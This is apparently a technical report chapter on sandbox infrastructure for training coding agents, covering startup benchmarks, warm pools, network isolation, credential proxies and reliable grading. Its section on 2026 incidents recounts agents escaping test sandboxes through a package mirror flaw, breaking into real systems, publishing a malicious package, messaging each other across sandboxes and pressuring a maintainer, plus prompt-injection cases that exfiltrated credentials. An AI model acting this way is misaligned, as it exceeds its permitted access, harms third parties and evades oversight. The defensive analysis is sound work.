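In the main test, 16 client programs together requested 10,000 small sandboxes. The three Kubernetes systems ran one at a time on the same 40 machines, with the image already in place. CubeSandbox ran on 42 other machines of the same type. Yan and colleagues counted a sandbox as delivered once it had run a command. The last column shows how many sandboxes were still running when the clients exited.

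| System | Delivered, of 10,000 | Time to deliver half | Time to deliver all | Left running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sandman* | 10,000 | 116 seconds | 308 seconds | 0 |
| agent-sandbox, default settings | 1,124 | – | – | 2,570 |
| agent-sandbox with retries | 6,459 | – | – | 2,913 |
| agent-sandbox with retries and pacing | 10,000 | 224 seconds | 576 seconds | 0 |
| agent-sandbox with retries, pacing and spreading | 10,000 | 198 seconds | 547 seconds | 0 |
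| OpenSandbox with pacing | 5,552 | – | – | 2,502 |
| CubeSandbox | 7,740 | – | – | 5 |
| CubeSandbox, retrying the first command | 8,860 | – | – | 61 |

With retries alone, agent-sandbox delivered about two-thirds of the sandboxes. It delivered all of them once the clients also sent their requests more slowly. *Sandman* needed both retries and slower requests too, and one of its earlier versions delivered only 4,087 sandboxes.

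*Sandman*'s 44% lead over the best agent-sandbox setup is less certain, because the researchers limited agent-sandbox to about 53 requests per second but allowed *Sandman* up to 320. They chose the lower limit to match the rate an earlier version of *Sandman* had achieved. At that rate, sending 10,000 requests takes more than three minutes. In repeated runs without network restrictions, where agent-sandbox used a single client program, it delivered all 10,000 sandboxes in 259 to 301 seconds and *Sandman* took 237 to 282. *Sandman* still delivered the first half much sooner, in about 100 seconds compared with at least 241.

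The team also spent more effort tuning its own system and ran most configurations only once. CubeSandbox had to run inside virtual machines, and its built-in readiness check didn't work on Amazon's setup, so its results are weak evidence of how it would perform on physical servers.

In a separate test, each client requested 300 sandboxes and canceled many of the requests within ten seconds. *Sandman* and agent-sandbox left no sandboxes running. OpenSandbox left sandboxes running for 191 of 215 canceled requests. The researchers had given those sandboxes a lifetime of four hours instead of the default ten minutes, so a normal installation would have removed them sooner.

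### Delay on every command

After a sandbox starts, the agent still has to wait for it at every step. Yan and colleagues measured this delay by running a command that does nothing, so nearly all the time was overhead. The table shows the time each system took to create a single sandbox and the delay per command. The last column multiplies the delay per command by 150.

| System | Median time to create one sandbox | Median delay per command | Delay over 150 commands |
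|---|---|---|---|
| *Sandman* | 2.18 seconds | 2.0 milliseconds | 0.3 seconds |
| agent-sandbox | 1.45 seconds | 14.3 milliseconds | 2.1 seconds |
| OpenSandbox | 2.46 seconds | 203.5 milliseconds | 30.5 seconds |

OpenSandbox creates a sandbox almost as quickly as *Sandman*, but its command delay adds half a minute over a long rollout. *Sandman* keeps a shell open in each sandbox, and the agent's tools send commands straight to that shell.

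CubeSandbox restored a smaller sandbox from its snapshot in 80 milliseconds. Its first command took another 151 milliseconds, and about one in five first commands had to be retried because the sandbox was not quite ready. A benchmark that timed only creation would not have included this delay or the retries.

### How long the GPUs wait for sandboxes

Amazon's training runs are asynchronous, so a slow sandbox doesn't delay training as long as the learner, the part of the system that updates the model, has enough finished rollouts to keep updating it.

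In three groups of production runs, the learner spent 65–78% of its time waiting for data. To find out why, Yan and colleagues traced 3,734 learner steps. For each wait, they identified the rollout whose completion ended it and measured what that rollout had been doing during the wait.

| What the rollout was doing | Share of the learner's total time |
|---|---|
| Waiting for its own sandbox | at most 0.9% |
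| Waiting for a new grading sandbox | 4.5–6.8% |
| Running one test suite | 8–11% |
| Running up to two test suites | 38% |

A delay in getting a grading sandbox probably slows training more than a delay in getting the agent's own sandbox. Grading happens at the end of a rollout, when the learner is more likely to be waiting. The agent's sandbox starts many minutes earlier, while the learner may still have other work.

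Removing a delay might save less than its full share of the time, because the learner might then wait for a different rollout. Faster setup could also let each place in the queue start its next rollout sooner, a benefit these figures don't include. Still, creating grading sandboxes instantly would probably have saved the learner a few percent of the time, while shorter test runs could have saved much more.

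*LEGO-RL*, from Huawei, reports a similar pattern across 3,699 training rollouts. The average rollout took 920 seconds. The agent's work, including the model's responses, took 91.3% of that time, grading took 3.9%, and sandbox setup took 2.3%. The 19-second gap between the fastest and slowest systems in the Daytona study would be about 2% of such a rollout.

### Starting sandboxes in advance

An operator can remove most of the startup delay by keeping a pool of sandboxes running. *NVIDIA NeMo Gym Sandbox Provider*, Agent Sandbox's guide to using it with Nvidia's training environments, says that getting a sandbox from such a pool typically takes less than a second, because the cluster has already assigned it to a machine and downloaded the image.

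Yan and colleagues tested a pool of ready sandboxes for grading in three pairs of training runs, each on 16 GPUs with 128 rollouts in progress. The pool had a sandbox ready for 93–96% of gradings and cut the typical wait from 6.2 seconds to 0.12. But the idle sandboxes reserved processors, so the runs with a pool used 2.46 times as many CPU-hours as those without.

The runs with a pool reached their 24th training step 9.4% sooner, but in two of the three pairs most of that lead came from the first step, which was about 400 seconds shorter. The pool removed much less waiting than that, so something else must have caused most of the first-step difference. Later steps were 8.7 seconds shorter on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 38.4 seconds shorter to 21.0 seconds longer.

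The pool may have saved time that this experiment was too small to detect. The traces suggest that it reduced the share of the learner's time spent waiting for grading sandboxes from 6% to 2%. A step took about 161 seconds without the pool, so the expected saving is at most roughly 6 seconds per step. With only three pairs, the experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 39 seconds or more.

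The pool added about 400 CPU-hours per run. At Amazon's prices, that costs about $20 if the server's price is divided among its CPUs, or $40 if it is divided by memory. The GPUs cost about $320 an hour, and a run took somewhat more than an hour. The pool would therefore have to shorten training by perhaps 5–10% to pay for itself, which is more than seems likely from the traces.

Deleting idle sandboxes sooner would make the pool cheaper to run. In replays of recorded runs, deleting them after 5 minutes instead of 35 cut their idle time roughly in half, and the pool still had a sandbox ready at least about 95% of the time. A pool that is too small can be worse than no pool. When the team limited a pool to 32 sandboxes and refilled it slowly, half the gradings waited for a new sandbox, typically for 39 seconds, and grading sandboxes took up 13.3% of the learner's time.

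A waiting sandbox is also usable only for tasks that need its image. Amazon's runs used at most 88 images, so the next request for the same image usually came within seconds. DSec's container jobs used more than 100,000 different workspaces in a week, and keeping even one sandbox ready for each would take a large share of the cluster.

### NitroBox and the conditions under which speed pays

*NitroBox*, a 2026 paper, reports a much larger benefit. For a 32-billion-parameter coding model trained with 32 sandboxes at a time, replacing Docker with NitroBox reduced training time by 30%, from 40.6 hours to 28.4. The model solved the same share of tasks with either system.

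Docker sends every request on a machine through one background service. NitroBox has no such service, so each sandbox starts, resets and stops independently. Sandboxes share their starting files through copy-on-write, and resetting one mostly means discarding the files it has changed. NitroBox also leaves out features for separating different users, which its designers consider unnecessary in training. Its sandboxes share the host's kernel, so they carry the same risk as ordinary containers.

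The software's own page, *nitrobox*, gives these times, measured on a desktop processor.

| Operation | Docker | NitroBox |
|---|---|---|
| Create a sandbox | 320 milliseconds | 25 milliseconds |
| Run a command | 17 milliseconds | 11 milliseconds |
| Reset a sandbox | 605 milliseconds | 16 milliseconds |
| Delete a sandbox | 217 milliseconds | 2 milliseconds |

These differences alone are too small to explain the result. NitroBox creates and deletes a sandbox about half a second faster than Docker. Half a second would be 30% of the time only if an entire rollout with Docker lasted less than two seconds.

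Docker slows down when many sandboxes compete for it, which makes the result more plausible. With 16 sandboxes running at once, the same page reports 32 commands per second for Docker and 655 for NitroBox. If the commands were spread evenly, each took about half a second with Docker, so a rollout with 50 commands would spend about 25 seconds running them. NitroBox would save nearly all of that time, so a rollout that lasted about 80 seconds with Docker would be 30% shorter.

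Two careful studies could therefore disagree partly because their rollouts differ in length. *LEGO-RL*'s average setup time of 22 seconds is a small part of a 15-minute repair task. For an agent that finishes its work in one minute, the same setup would take up more than a quarter of the total time.

Delays also waste more time in synchronous training, because the learner has to wait for the slowest rollout in each batch. *Heddle* (2026), which describes a system for scheduling rollouts, found that the slowest rollout in a coding workload took more than four times as long as the median. A slow sandbox setup can easily make a rollout the slowest in its batch. In *LEGO-RL*'s records, the median setup took 7.7 seconds, but one in a hundred took more than 275 seconds. At that rate, a batch of 128 rollouts has a 72% chance of including at least one setup that slow.

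Running training asynchronously can save more time than using a faster sandbox. In 7.5 hours, *LEGO-RL* completed seven training steps asynchronously and three synchronously. The asynchronous run had faster GPUs. After correcting for that, the estimated time per step was 1.0 hour asynchronously and 1.9 hours synchronously.

Even synchronous training can lose less time to sandbox delays if the GPUs work on other rollouts while one waits for its sandbox. *Part II* (2025), a paper on the ROLL Flash training system, reports that this cut training time from 10.22 hours to 8.32 for software repair and from 13.37 hours to 8.44 for household tasks in a simulated home. In simulations, the benefit grew as delays varied more.

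Finally, setup time depends heavily on whether the image is ready. *LEGO-RL*'s sandboxes took a median of 36.2 seconds to set up when they installed their software from a Dockerfile, compared with 1.04 seconds from a prebuilt image. Missing images also cause some of the longest delays. *RollArt* (2025) describes a production run on more than 3,000 GPUs in which long setup failures disrupted 7 of 60 training rounds. Causes included failed image downloads and unstable networks. After the operators had machines check a cache first, more than 99.99% of setups finished within a minute. The system also starts a few more sandboxes than it needs, so it doesn't have to wait for the slowest.

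NitroBox's 30% figure is believable for short rollouts on a machine where Docker is overloaded, especially if training is synchronous. Amazon had less to gain from a faster sandbox because its rollouts were long, its training was asynchronous and its machines usually had the images already. Before replacing its sandbox system, an operator should trace what the learner waits for, as Yan and colleagues did. If most of the waits are for slow test suites or long model responses, the operator will gain more by working on those.

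## Network access and credentials

Part of the time it takes to create a sandbox is spent on security. Yan and colleagues found that Amazon's *Sandman* took a median of 2.2 seconds to create a single sandbox without its network rules and 3.7 seconds with them. If an operator leaves the rules out to save time, even a perfect kernel boundary would protect little more than the machine itself. Code that can reach a company's database and read its password can delete the data without escaping the sandbox.

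In an internal security exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One of the steps was to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A filter for suspicious content had nothing unusual to detect because the instructions came from the user. Either blocking the connection or keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach would have prevented this.

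### Blocking outbound traffic by default

An operator can block every connection that starts inside a sandbox and then make exceptions. The block prevents code from sending data out, downloading more tools or contacting other systems, whether the cause is a mistake, a malicious package or the model's own choice.

*Sandman* prevents its software-repair sandboxes from opening any connections to the outside. Before the agent's container starts, two helper containers install packet-filter rules, one set for outbound traffic and one for inbound. The outbound rules allow only traffic within the sandbox and replies to connections from outside. The agent is root in its container, but the container lacks the capability needed to change the rules.

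The extra 1.5 seconds is negligible for a rollout that lasts 15 minutes. The added delay was also modest for a burst of 10,000 sandboxes, which took 315 seconds with both sets of rules and at most 282 seconds without them.

Blocking all network access breaks package installation and any test that needs the internet. Yan and colleagues graded the known correct fixes for the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks with and without outbound traffic blocked, and the verdicts differed for 11 of them.

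An operator also needs to check that the rules are installed. Yan and colleagues tested six live sandboxes labeled as having no outbound access, and all six could reach the internet. They came from the standard version of the provider, the component that creates sandboxes, and only a modified version installed the rules. The 2,540 other sandboxes with that label did have the rules. The provider now applies the label only if it also installs the rules. Before grading, a small program inside the sandbox tests whether the sandbox's network access matches what the job requested.

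### Lists of allowed destinations

Agents that install software usually need some network access. On DSec, the DeepSeek platform described by Huang and colleagues, the training framework lists the domains and package services that each task may use. DSec enforces the list with eBPF, a Linux feature for running small programs inside the kernel. Each sandbox has its own eBPF programs, which check the address, port and protocol of its traffic and reject anything not on the list. DSec can change the rules while a sandbox is running, so a task could have access to a package index during setup and lose it before the agent starts work.

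An allowlist blocks connections to all unlisted sites, including ones the agent has a good reason to visit. If a build script downloads a file from an unlisted site, the build fails until someone adds the site.

An allowed destination may also be usable in ways the operator did not intend. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, has to contact Anthropic's servers, so their address was on its list of allowed destinations. An outside report to Anthropic showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on those servers. The proxy let the upload through because its destination was on the list.

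Anthropic now treats each entry on the list as permission to use every function at that address. It added a proxy inside the virtual machine that forwards requests to Anthropic only if they carry that machine's own session token. Filters like DSec's, which check only addresses, ports and protocols, could not tell the two accounts apart.

### Package mirrors

A package mirror is an internal server that supplies copies of public software packages. Sandboxes can install software from it without connecting to the internet, which prevents them from sending data to arbitrary websites. But they can install only what the mirror offers, and Huang and colleagues warn that an outage can make agents fail their tasks and corrupt the rewards. DSec therefore runs several copies of services such as mirrors behind one address, and its network switches redirect traffic within seconds if a copy fails.

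Some mirrors download missing packages from the internet on request. Such a mirror has the internet access that the sandboxes lack and accepts requests from untrusted code, so a flaw in it can give the sandboxes a way out. DeepSeek's agents obtained code hosted on GitHub through a mirror for Go-language packages without needing a flaw. An operator can reduce both risks by filling the mirror in advance and giving it no internet connection, but must then predict which packages the tasks will need.

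### The cloud metadata service

On a rented cloud machine, the metadata service has a fixed internal address and can supply temporary credentials for the cloud account. An agent that obtains these credentials may be able to do anything the operator has permitted the machine to do, such as read stored data. The setup in Google's gVisor tutorial blocks access to the service.

*Sandman*'s outbound rules block this address. Without them, a sandbox could obtain access tokens for the metadata service, because the cluster lets the service's replies travel far enough to reach containers. Two early groups of training runs, which together used about 290,000 sandboxes, lacked these rules. Yan and colleagues deliberately did not test whether a sandbox could then obtain the machine's credentials. Some of the cluster's other workloads remain exposed.

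Blocking the service breaks programs that get their cloud credentials from it. A task that needs cloud storage must then get access another way, preferably limited to the files for that task.

### Authenticating inbound calls

Outbound rules don't restrict incoming connections, so an unrelated container could issue commands in the sandboxes described earlier even though they already had *Sandman*'s outbound rules. Each sandbox now has its own access token, and the program that runs the agent's commands requires it for everything except health checks. Inbound rules let only the training job's containers and the host machine connect to that program.

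These controls stop other users of the cluster from changing a sandbox's files or its grade. They also break any component that doesn't have the token or isn't on the list, so every path through the system has to support them. In one earlier experiment, 4.3% of gradings used a fallback path that created sandboxes without tokens. The older versions kept no log of requests, so Yan and colleagues can't tell whether anyone misused the open access.

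DeepSeek keeps its sandboxes on a separate network from its GPU servers, which run trusted training code. DSec's entry servers are the only connection between the two. Anyone creating or deleting a sandbox has to authenticate first. Agents can manage sandboxes too, but they can pass on only permissions and resources they already have.

An agent inside a sandbox doesn't have to get past these network checks to attack the service that runs its commands. DeepSeek's agents tried to send that service forged requests, which is one reason DSec also restricts agents with AppArmor.

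### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

An agent cannot leak a credential that never enters its sandbox. A proxy outside the sandbox can add the credential to each request, as SideKernel's proxy does with Claude's login details. An operator can also configure the proxy to refuse requests that the task doesn't need.

Keeping the key behind a proxy prevents theft, but the agent can still misuse the access while it is running. If the proxy pushes code to a repository on request, a deceived agent can use it to push harmful code. The key should therefore grant as few permissions as possible, such as read-only access to a database.

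Anthropic keeps a Cowork user's login details in the password store on the user's computer. Cowork's virtual machine gets a token that has fewer permissions, lasts for one session, and can be revoked without affecting the user's login. *Sandman*'s agents run outside the sandboxes, so their connection to the model never passes through one. *Sandman* also removes the Kubernetes credentials that a container can otherwise receive.

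Some tools won't start if they can't find a key in a file or setting, so the operator may have to supply a fake one. For encrypted web requests, the proxy has to decrypt the request to add the key, and the sandbox has to be set up to trust the proxy's security certificate. Programs that accept only one particular certificate will still fail to connect. The proxy also holds all the keys, which makes it a valuable target.

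### How Anthropic limits what its products can reach

In May 2026, Anthropic described how it combines these controls in three products. It first limits what the agent can reach, rather than relying on the model to resist every attack. In a test of prompt injection, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. Anthropic chooses the boundary for each product based on how well its users can supervise the agent.

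| Product | Where the agent's code runs | What the user has to judge | What a misled agent could damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, the chat service | A gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with new storage for each session | Nothing | Temporary files in the container |
| Claude Code, for programmers | A process sandbox on the user's computer | Commands that need more access | The project folder |
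| Claude Cowork, for office work | A virtual machine on the user's computer | Which folders to share | The shared folders |

Claude Code can ask users about risky commands because most of its users are developers. Many Cowork users could not judge such commands, so Cowork has a fixed boundary. Users can share a folder as read-only, as writable, or as writable without permission to delete. Cowork must resolve symbolic links before it checks permissions, because a link inside a shared folder could otherwise open files outside it.

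At first, the whole agent ran inside Cowork's virtual machine, so the product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the harness outside and left only code execution inside. It also moved out the local tool programs that users can connect to Claude, partly because some need access to databases and other software on the user's computer. The virtual machine no longer restricts those programs, so users and administrators have to decide which ones to trust.

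The virtual machine also hides the agent's activity from the security software that companies install on their computers. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterward, but they can't watch the agent live in the same way.

Anthropic reports that gVisor, seccomp and the virtualization software have been dependable, while the proxy it wrote let files out. This is the company's assessment of its own products, but it has little reason to exaggerate a fault in its own code. Operators with limited time for security reviews should probably spend most of it on custom parts like the proxy.

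### Agents that reached outside systems in 2026

In July and August 2026, three organizations disclosed that agents in their security tests had acted against real systems. The tests measured hacking ability, so the operators had turned off or reduced some of the models' usual safeguards.

OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for solutions to ExploitGym, the test they were taking, and obtained some from Hugging Face's production database. They also used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services. Their sandboxes had no direct internet access but could reach a package mirror that did. The models got through the mirror by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in its software, then moved through OpenAI's research network.

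OpenAI gave a fuller account in August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents had first reached the internet through the mirror in May, during training. One team noticed, but the leaders who handled a later outage of the mirror did not know how serious the problem was. They rebuilt the mirror and resumed testing, and agents got through again. Agents also used the mirror to leave messages for one another, which let them share discoveries between sandboxes that were supposed to be separate. Before OpenAI stopped the tests, agents had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. The company found no effect on customer data.

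OpenAI is moving model-written code into more isolated sandboxes and has added network controls meant to ensure that a single compromised service no longer provides a route to the internet. For its more capable models, it now requires automated monitors to read the model's reasoning during all training and testing with tools. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring after studying the incident.

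OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on July 30 that Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left internet access on.

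In the most serious case, Claude obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published a harmful package on Python's public package index, where it stayed up for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and Claude used credentials from one of them, a security company's system, to go further. In the third, Claude entered a company's web application but stopped after recognizing that the target was real. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the activity.

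In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records, including many from training, and found no others as serious.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the tests had depended largely on a single layer of protection, the setup of the environment. Anthropic has since moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger sandboxes and added a monitor that can block an action before it runs. Outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards now have to follow these rules:

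- The sandbox has no internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside.
- Testers check this setup before every evaluation. They also have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.
- The prompt tells the model what it must not access, instead of claiming that access is impossible.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 included such actions, as did one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs were not fully independent, because some agents reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left online.

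In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. AISI had placed too few limits on what the agents could do online. No technical boundary failed, since the agents never tried to break out of their sandboxes. AISI noticed the activity when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and it stopped the runs within an hour of the alert.

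AISI already had detailed network controls in its other tests and is now adding them to these. Staff will have to justify any internet access, and a monitor will watch each test while it runs.

### Configuration errors or capable models

Correct network settings would have prevented several of these incidents. Anthropic thinks none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. OpenAI reported that its models also reached the public internet in tests by Irregular that were supposed to be isolated. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes a similar testing error at Meta, after which a model exploited a flaw at another company. In the same article, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects to the phrase "going rogue" because it can hide human decisions, such as asking an AI system to hack.

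This explanation fits OpenAI's case less well. Its engineers had tested the sandbox and blocked direct internet access, but the models still found a previously unknown flaw in the one service they could use. Letting every sandbox use a mirror with internet access was a weak design, but it would have been much less dangerous with models that could not find such flaws.

The same network settings also become riskier as models become more capable. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough. In Anthropic's incidents, the models used basic techniques but kept working for 10 to 34 hours. A weaker model with the same access would probably have given up or achieved little.

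A model's behavior matters as well as its capabilities. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but by September it had concluded that the models dismissed strong evidence that their targets were real. In a simulated exercise with a similar error, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well those rates predict behavior on real systems. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, told Scientific American that similar behavior at several companies suggests a stubborn problem rather than a quirk of one company's training.

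Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organizations, spent six days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face incident. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. That is a good reason to improve the models too, but not to delay network controls, which would already have stopped the accidental connections.

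Monitoring would have helped in every case. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents involved different failures but that nobody was monitoring the agents properly. Anthropic tested some of its newer monitors on records of the incidents. The monitors that review a model's reasoning after a run missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated, but the monitors that block actions during a run reliably caught the behavior.

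Operators can also avoid giving agents unsolvable tasks. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed in their messages. AISI found that errors in some prompts had made its challenge seem impossible within the rules, although some agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve it properly. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that each challenge has a solution.

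Training operators face some of the same risks, since OpenAI's agents first got through the package mirror during training. A project that trains only on software repair can close that route by preinstalling each task's packages in its image and blocking all outbound traffic, as *Sandman* does.

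## Making test results reliable enough to train on

Blocked outbound traffic, a full disk or a low memory limit can make a correct fix fail its tests, and training then discourages correct work. Sometimes a wrong fix, or one that the agent copied from somewhere, passes the tests, and training encourages more fixes like it.

### How a sandbox fault becomes a training fault

Like GRPO, *LEGO-RL* compares a group of attempts at the same task. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it uses this formula:

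advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes the model's choices in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a model tries a task eight times and succeeds twice. Each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If the sandbox crashes while grading one of the successes and the system records a zero, that attempt's advantage drops to −0.38, the same as the six real failures now get.

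A false zero can do more damage on easy tasks. If all eight attempts succeed and are scored correctly, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If one of them is wrongly scored zero, that correct attempt gets an advantage of −2.65, and the group's only training signal is wrong. Groups in which every attempt succeeds become more common as the model improves.

These faults can be frequent. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes training runs that often crashed or improved slowly. The developers first blamed their learning algorithm and spent considerable effort adjusting it. When they examined a sample of early rollouts, about 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox. They traced much of the problem to two faults:

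- Large images had filled about 95% of the disk space, so the machines were constantly deleting files to make room. The resulting delays caused timeouts that spoiled 6–7% of rollouts.
- Settings applied when a sandbox started could override the ones the grader needed, which gave wrong results for another 6–7% of samples.

At the second rate, a group of eight attempts would have about a 40% chance of containing at least one wrong reward, if the errors were independent. After the developers fixed most of the faults, the overall rate fell from 16% to below 2%, and training collapsed about a tenth as often. This was a before-and-after comparison during development, so other changes may have helped.

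Some studies suggest that training can tolerate random grading errors, as *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) notes. One such study, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), flipped test results at random and drew new errors each time a task came up. It did not model errors that recur on the same tasks.

Sandbox faults often recur, and they can depend on what the agent does. If running a large test suite sometimes exhausts the memory, agents that test their work thoroughly will more often get a score of zero caused by the sandbox, and the model may learn to test less. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Avalon-M1*, a report on training teams of agents, that such zeros bias learning rather than just adding noise.

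### From the agent's sandbox to a score

A sound grading process starts by extracting only the agent's changes. If a task's image already contains edits to the repository, those edits become part of the extracted patch, which may then fail to apply because the grading sandbox contains them too. When that happens, *Sandman*'s grader reverts the image's edits and tries again. It did this in 165 of the 640 gradings in the validation run. Those 165 came from six tasks on which agents had succeeded in 72 of 168 attempts, and without the retry, nearly all of those successes could have scored zero.

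The grader then applies the patch in a separate clean sandbox. The tests still have to run the agent's code there, so that code could interfere with its own grade. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), the grading container receives only the repository's Git data. It keeps the hidden tests in files that only root can read and runs the agent's code as an ordinary user.

Files that an agent changes or leaves behind can interfere with grading, so the grader must do more than copy in the official tests. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports 44 runs in which an agent's edits to saved test results prevented the official tests from being installed. In other cases, compiled Python files left over from the agent's work made the grader test the original code instead of the fix. The revised grader restores the test data and deletes compiled files before it begins.

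Tests also have to run under known conditions. The program that checks *Sandman*'s grading sandboxes compares their network access, processor and memory limits, user account, time limit, time zone and Python random hash seed with what the job declared. Yan and colleagues had found that omitting the time limit could cut tests off after 300 seconds instead of 1,800, making correct fixes fail. In stored readings from 85 sandboxes, the program found memory limits of 16 gigabytes where the job had declared 8, or the reverse.

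The system has to separate infrastructure failures from test failures. *Sandman* retries when it detects an infrastructure failure. If retrying produces no result, the trainer collects a new attempt instead of recording a zero. A patch that fails the tests, or still cannot be applied, scores zero. *LEGO-RL* excludes attempts with failed sandboxes from the training calculation. These made up 2.4% to 7.1% of attempts, depending on the agent's harness.

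The cause of a failure is not always clear. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) scores an attempt as zero if the agent's own code runs forever or uses up its memory, but excludes the attempt if another sandbox caused the crash. According to the paper, there is no exact rule for telling these cases apart when an agent can run arbitrary code. *LEGO-RL* excludes attempts that run out of time, so agents aren't penalized for slow machines or for wasting time. Excluding too many failures makes the overall results look better than they were, while scoring them all as zero penalizes agents for faults they didn't cause.

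### The same patch, different verdicts

Yan and colleagues tested how much grading conditions affect results by grading the known correct fix for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They varied eight settings, each with two options: processor quota, number of usable cores, memory limit, outbound network access, user account, shared memory, hash seed and time zone. They chose 16 of the 256 possible combinations to separate the effect of each setting, and graded every fix twice under each one.

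| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Same correct verdict throughout | 481 |
| Changed when outbound traffic was blocked | 11 |
| Changed with the processor settings | 4 |
| Failed consistently because of the image | 2 |
| Changed unpredictably | 2 |

The verdict on 15 tasks (3%) therefore depended on the conditions. In a separate check of 2,401 SWE-Gym tasks, the same was true of 115 (4.8%). Another 22 SWE-Gym tasks, all from one data-processing library, ran out of memory with 8 gigabytes but passed with 16.

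These shares are small, but the errors repeat every time the model trains on those tasks. The true shares could also be higher, because an agent's fix may depend on settings that don't affect the known fix. Yan and colleagues saw this with some agent patches, whose test results changed with the user account. Differences between gVisor and Linux can cause the same kind of error.

### Checking each task before training

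Before training, *Sandman* now checks every task under the conditions the job will use. The known correct fix has to pass twice, and an empty patch has to fail twice. The first requirement catches missing software, blocked downloads and limits that are too low. The second catches tests that would reward an agent for doing nothing.

An empty patch passed the tests for two Django tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One group of Amazon's production runs had already trained on both tasks. Under stricter tests, 19–23% of the rewarded attempts at those tasks were wrong, or about 0.3% of all rewards in that group.

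Each check takes 0.06 to 0.14 sandbox-hours, or less than three cents at the sandbox prices estimated earlier. Even for thousands of tasks, this costs very little compared with the GPUs. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) applies the same check to 580 tasks. Every correct fix passed, but one task also accepted an empty patch, so the author removed that task.

The check tests the grader with stored patches, so it cannot reveal a fault in how the system extracts an agent's changes. A test can also accept the known fix, fail the empty patch and still reject another correct solution. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder collection, are broken in ways that better sandboxes cannot fix.

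### Reusing a grading sandbox

Creating a new sandbox for every grading takes time, so Yan and colleagues tested whether they could safely reuse old ones. Resetting the repository with Git was not enough, because tests can also change installed packages, system files and running processes. *Sandman* records this state when it creates the sandbox, compares the sandbox with that record after each grading, and either restores the original state or deletes the sandbox. It reuses each sandbox at most eight times.

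They tested this with 787 gradings for each method, using real patches and deliberately planted leftovers. An ordinary reset gave 64 wrong results, while checked reuse gave none. In a training comparison, the researchers regraded patches in new sandboxes, and the results matched for 3,642 of the 3,646 patches first graded in reused sandboxes. Three of the four disagreements came from one sandbox with an unexplained fault in its test program, and the fourth from an unreliable test.

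How often a sandbox can be reused depends on the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the checks required a new sandbox in only 8 of 64,199 cases. On SWE-Gym, they required one in 593 of 2,505 cases (23.7%), mostly because the tests had rebuilt files or changed package records.

Reuse reduced the number of sandboxes created per grading by 29% compared with a pool of single-use ones. But reused sandboxes, like other pre-started ones, occupy memory and processors while waiting for their next job. When Yan and colleagues replayed eight recorded workloads, creating a new sandbox for each grading used the least sandbox time, so reuse is off by default.

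The grader in *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) builds the agent's program once, saves a snapshot, and runs each test case in its own copy, which it then deletes. This avoids repeating the setup, and nothing from one case can affect another. The method depends on fast snapshots, but where those are available it is simpler than checking everything a test might have changed.

### A training study with an unclear result

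The one direct test of *Sandman*'s changes does not show the improvement in models expected from a more careful grading process. Yan and colleagues trained six pairs of models for 150 steps each. One model in each pair used the original grading process, and the other used checked tasks, reused sandboxes and access tokens. They then gave each model eight attempts at 112 tasks that neither had trained on.

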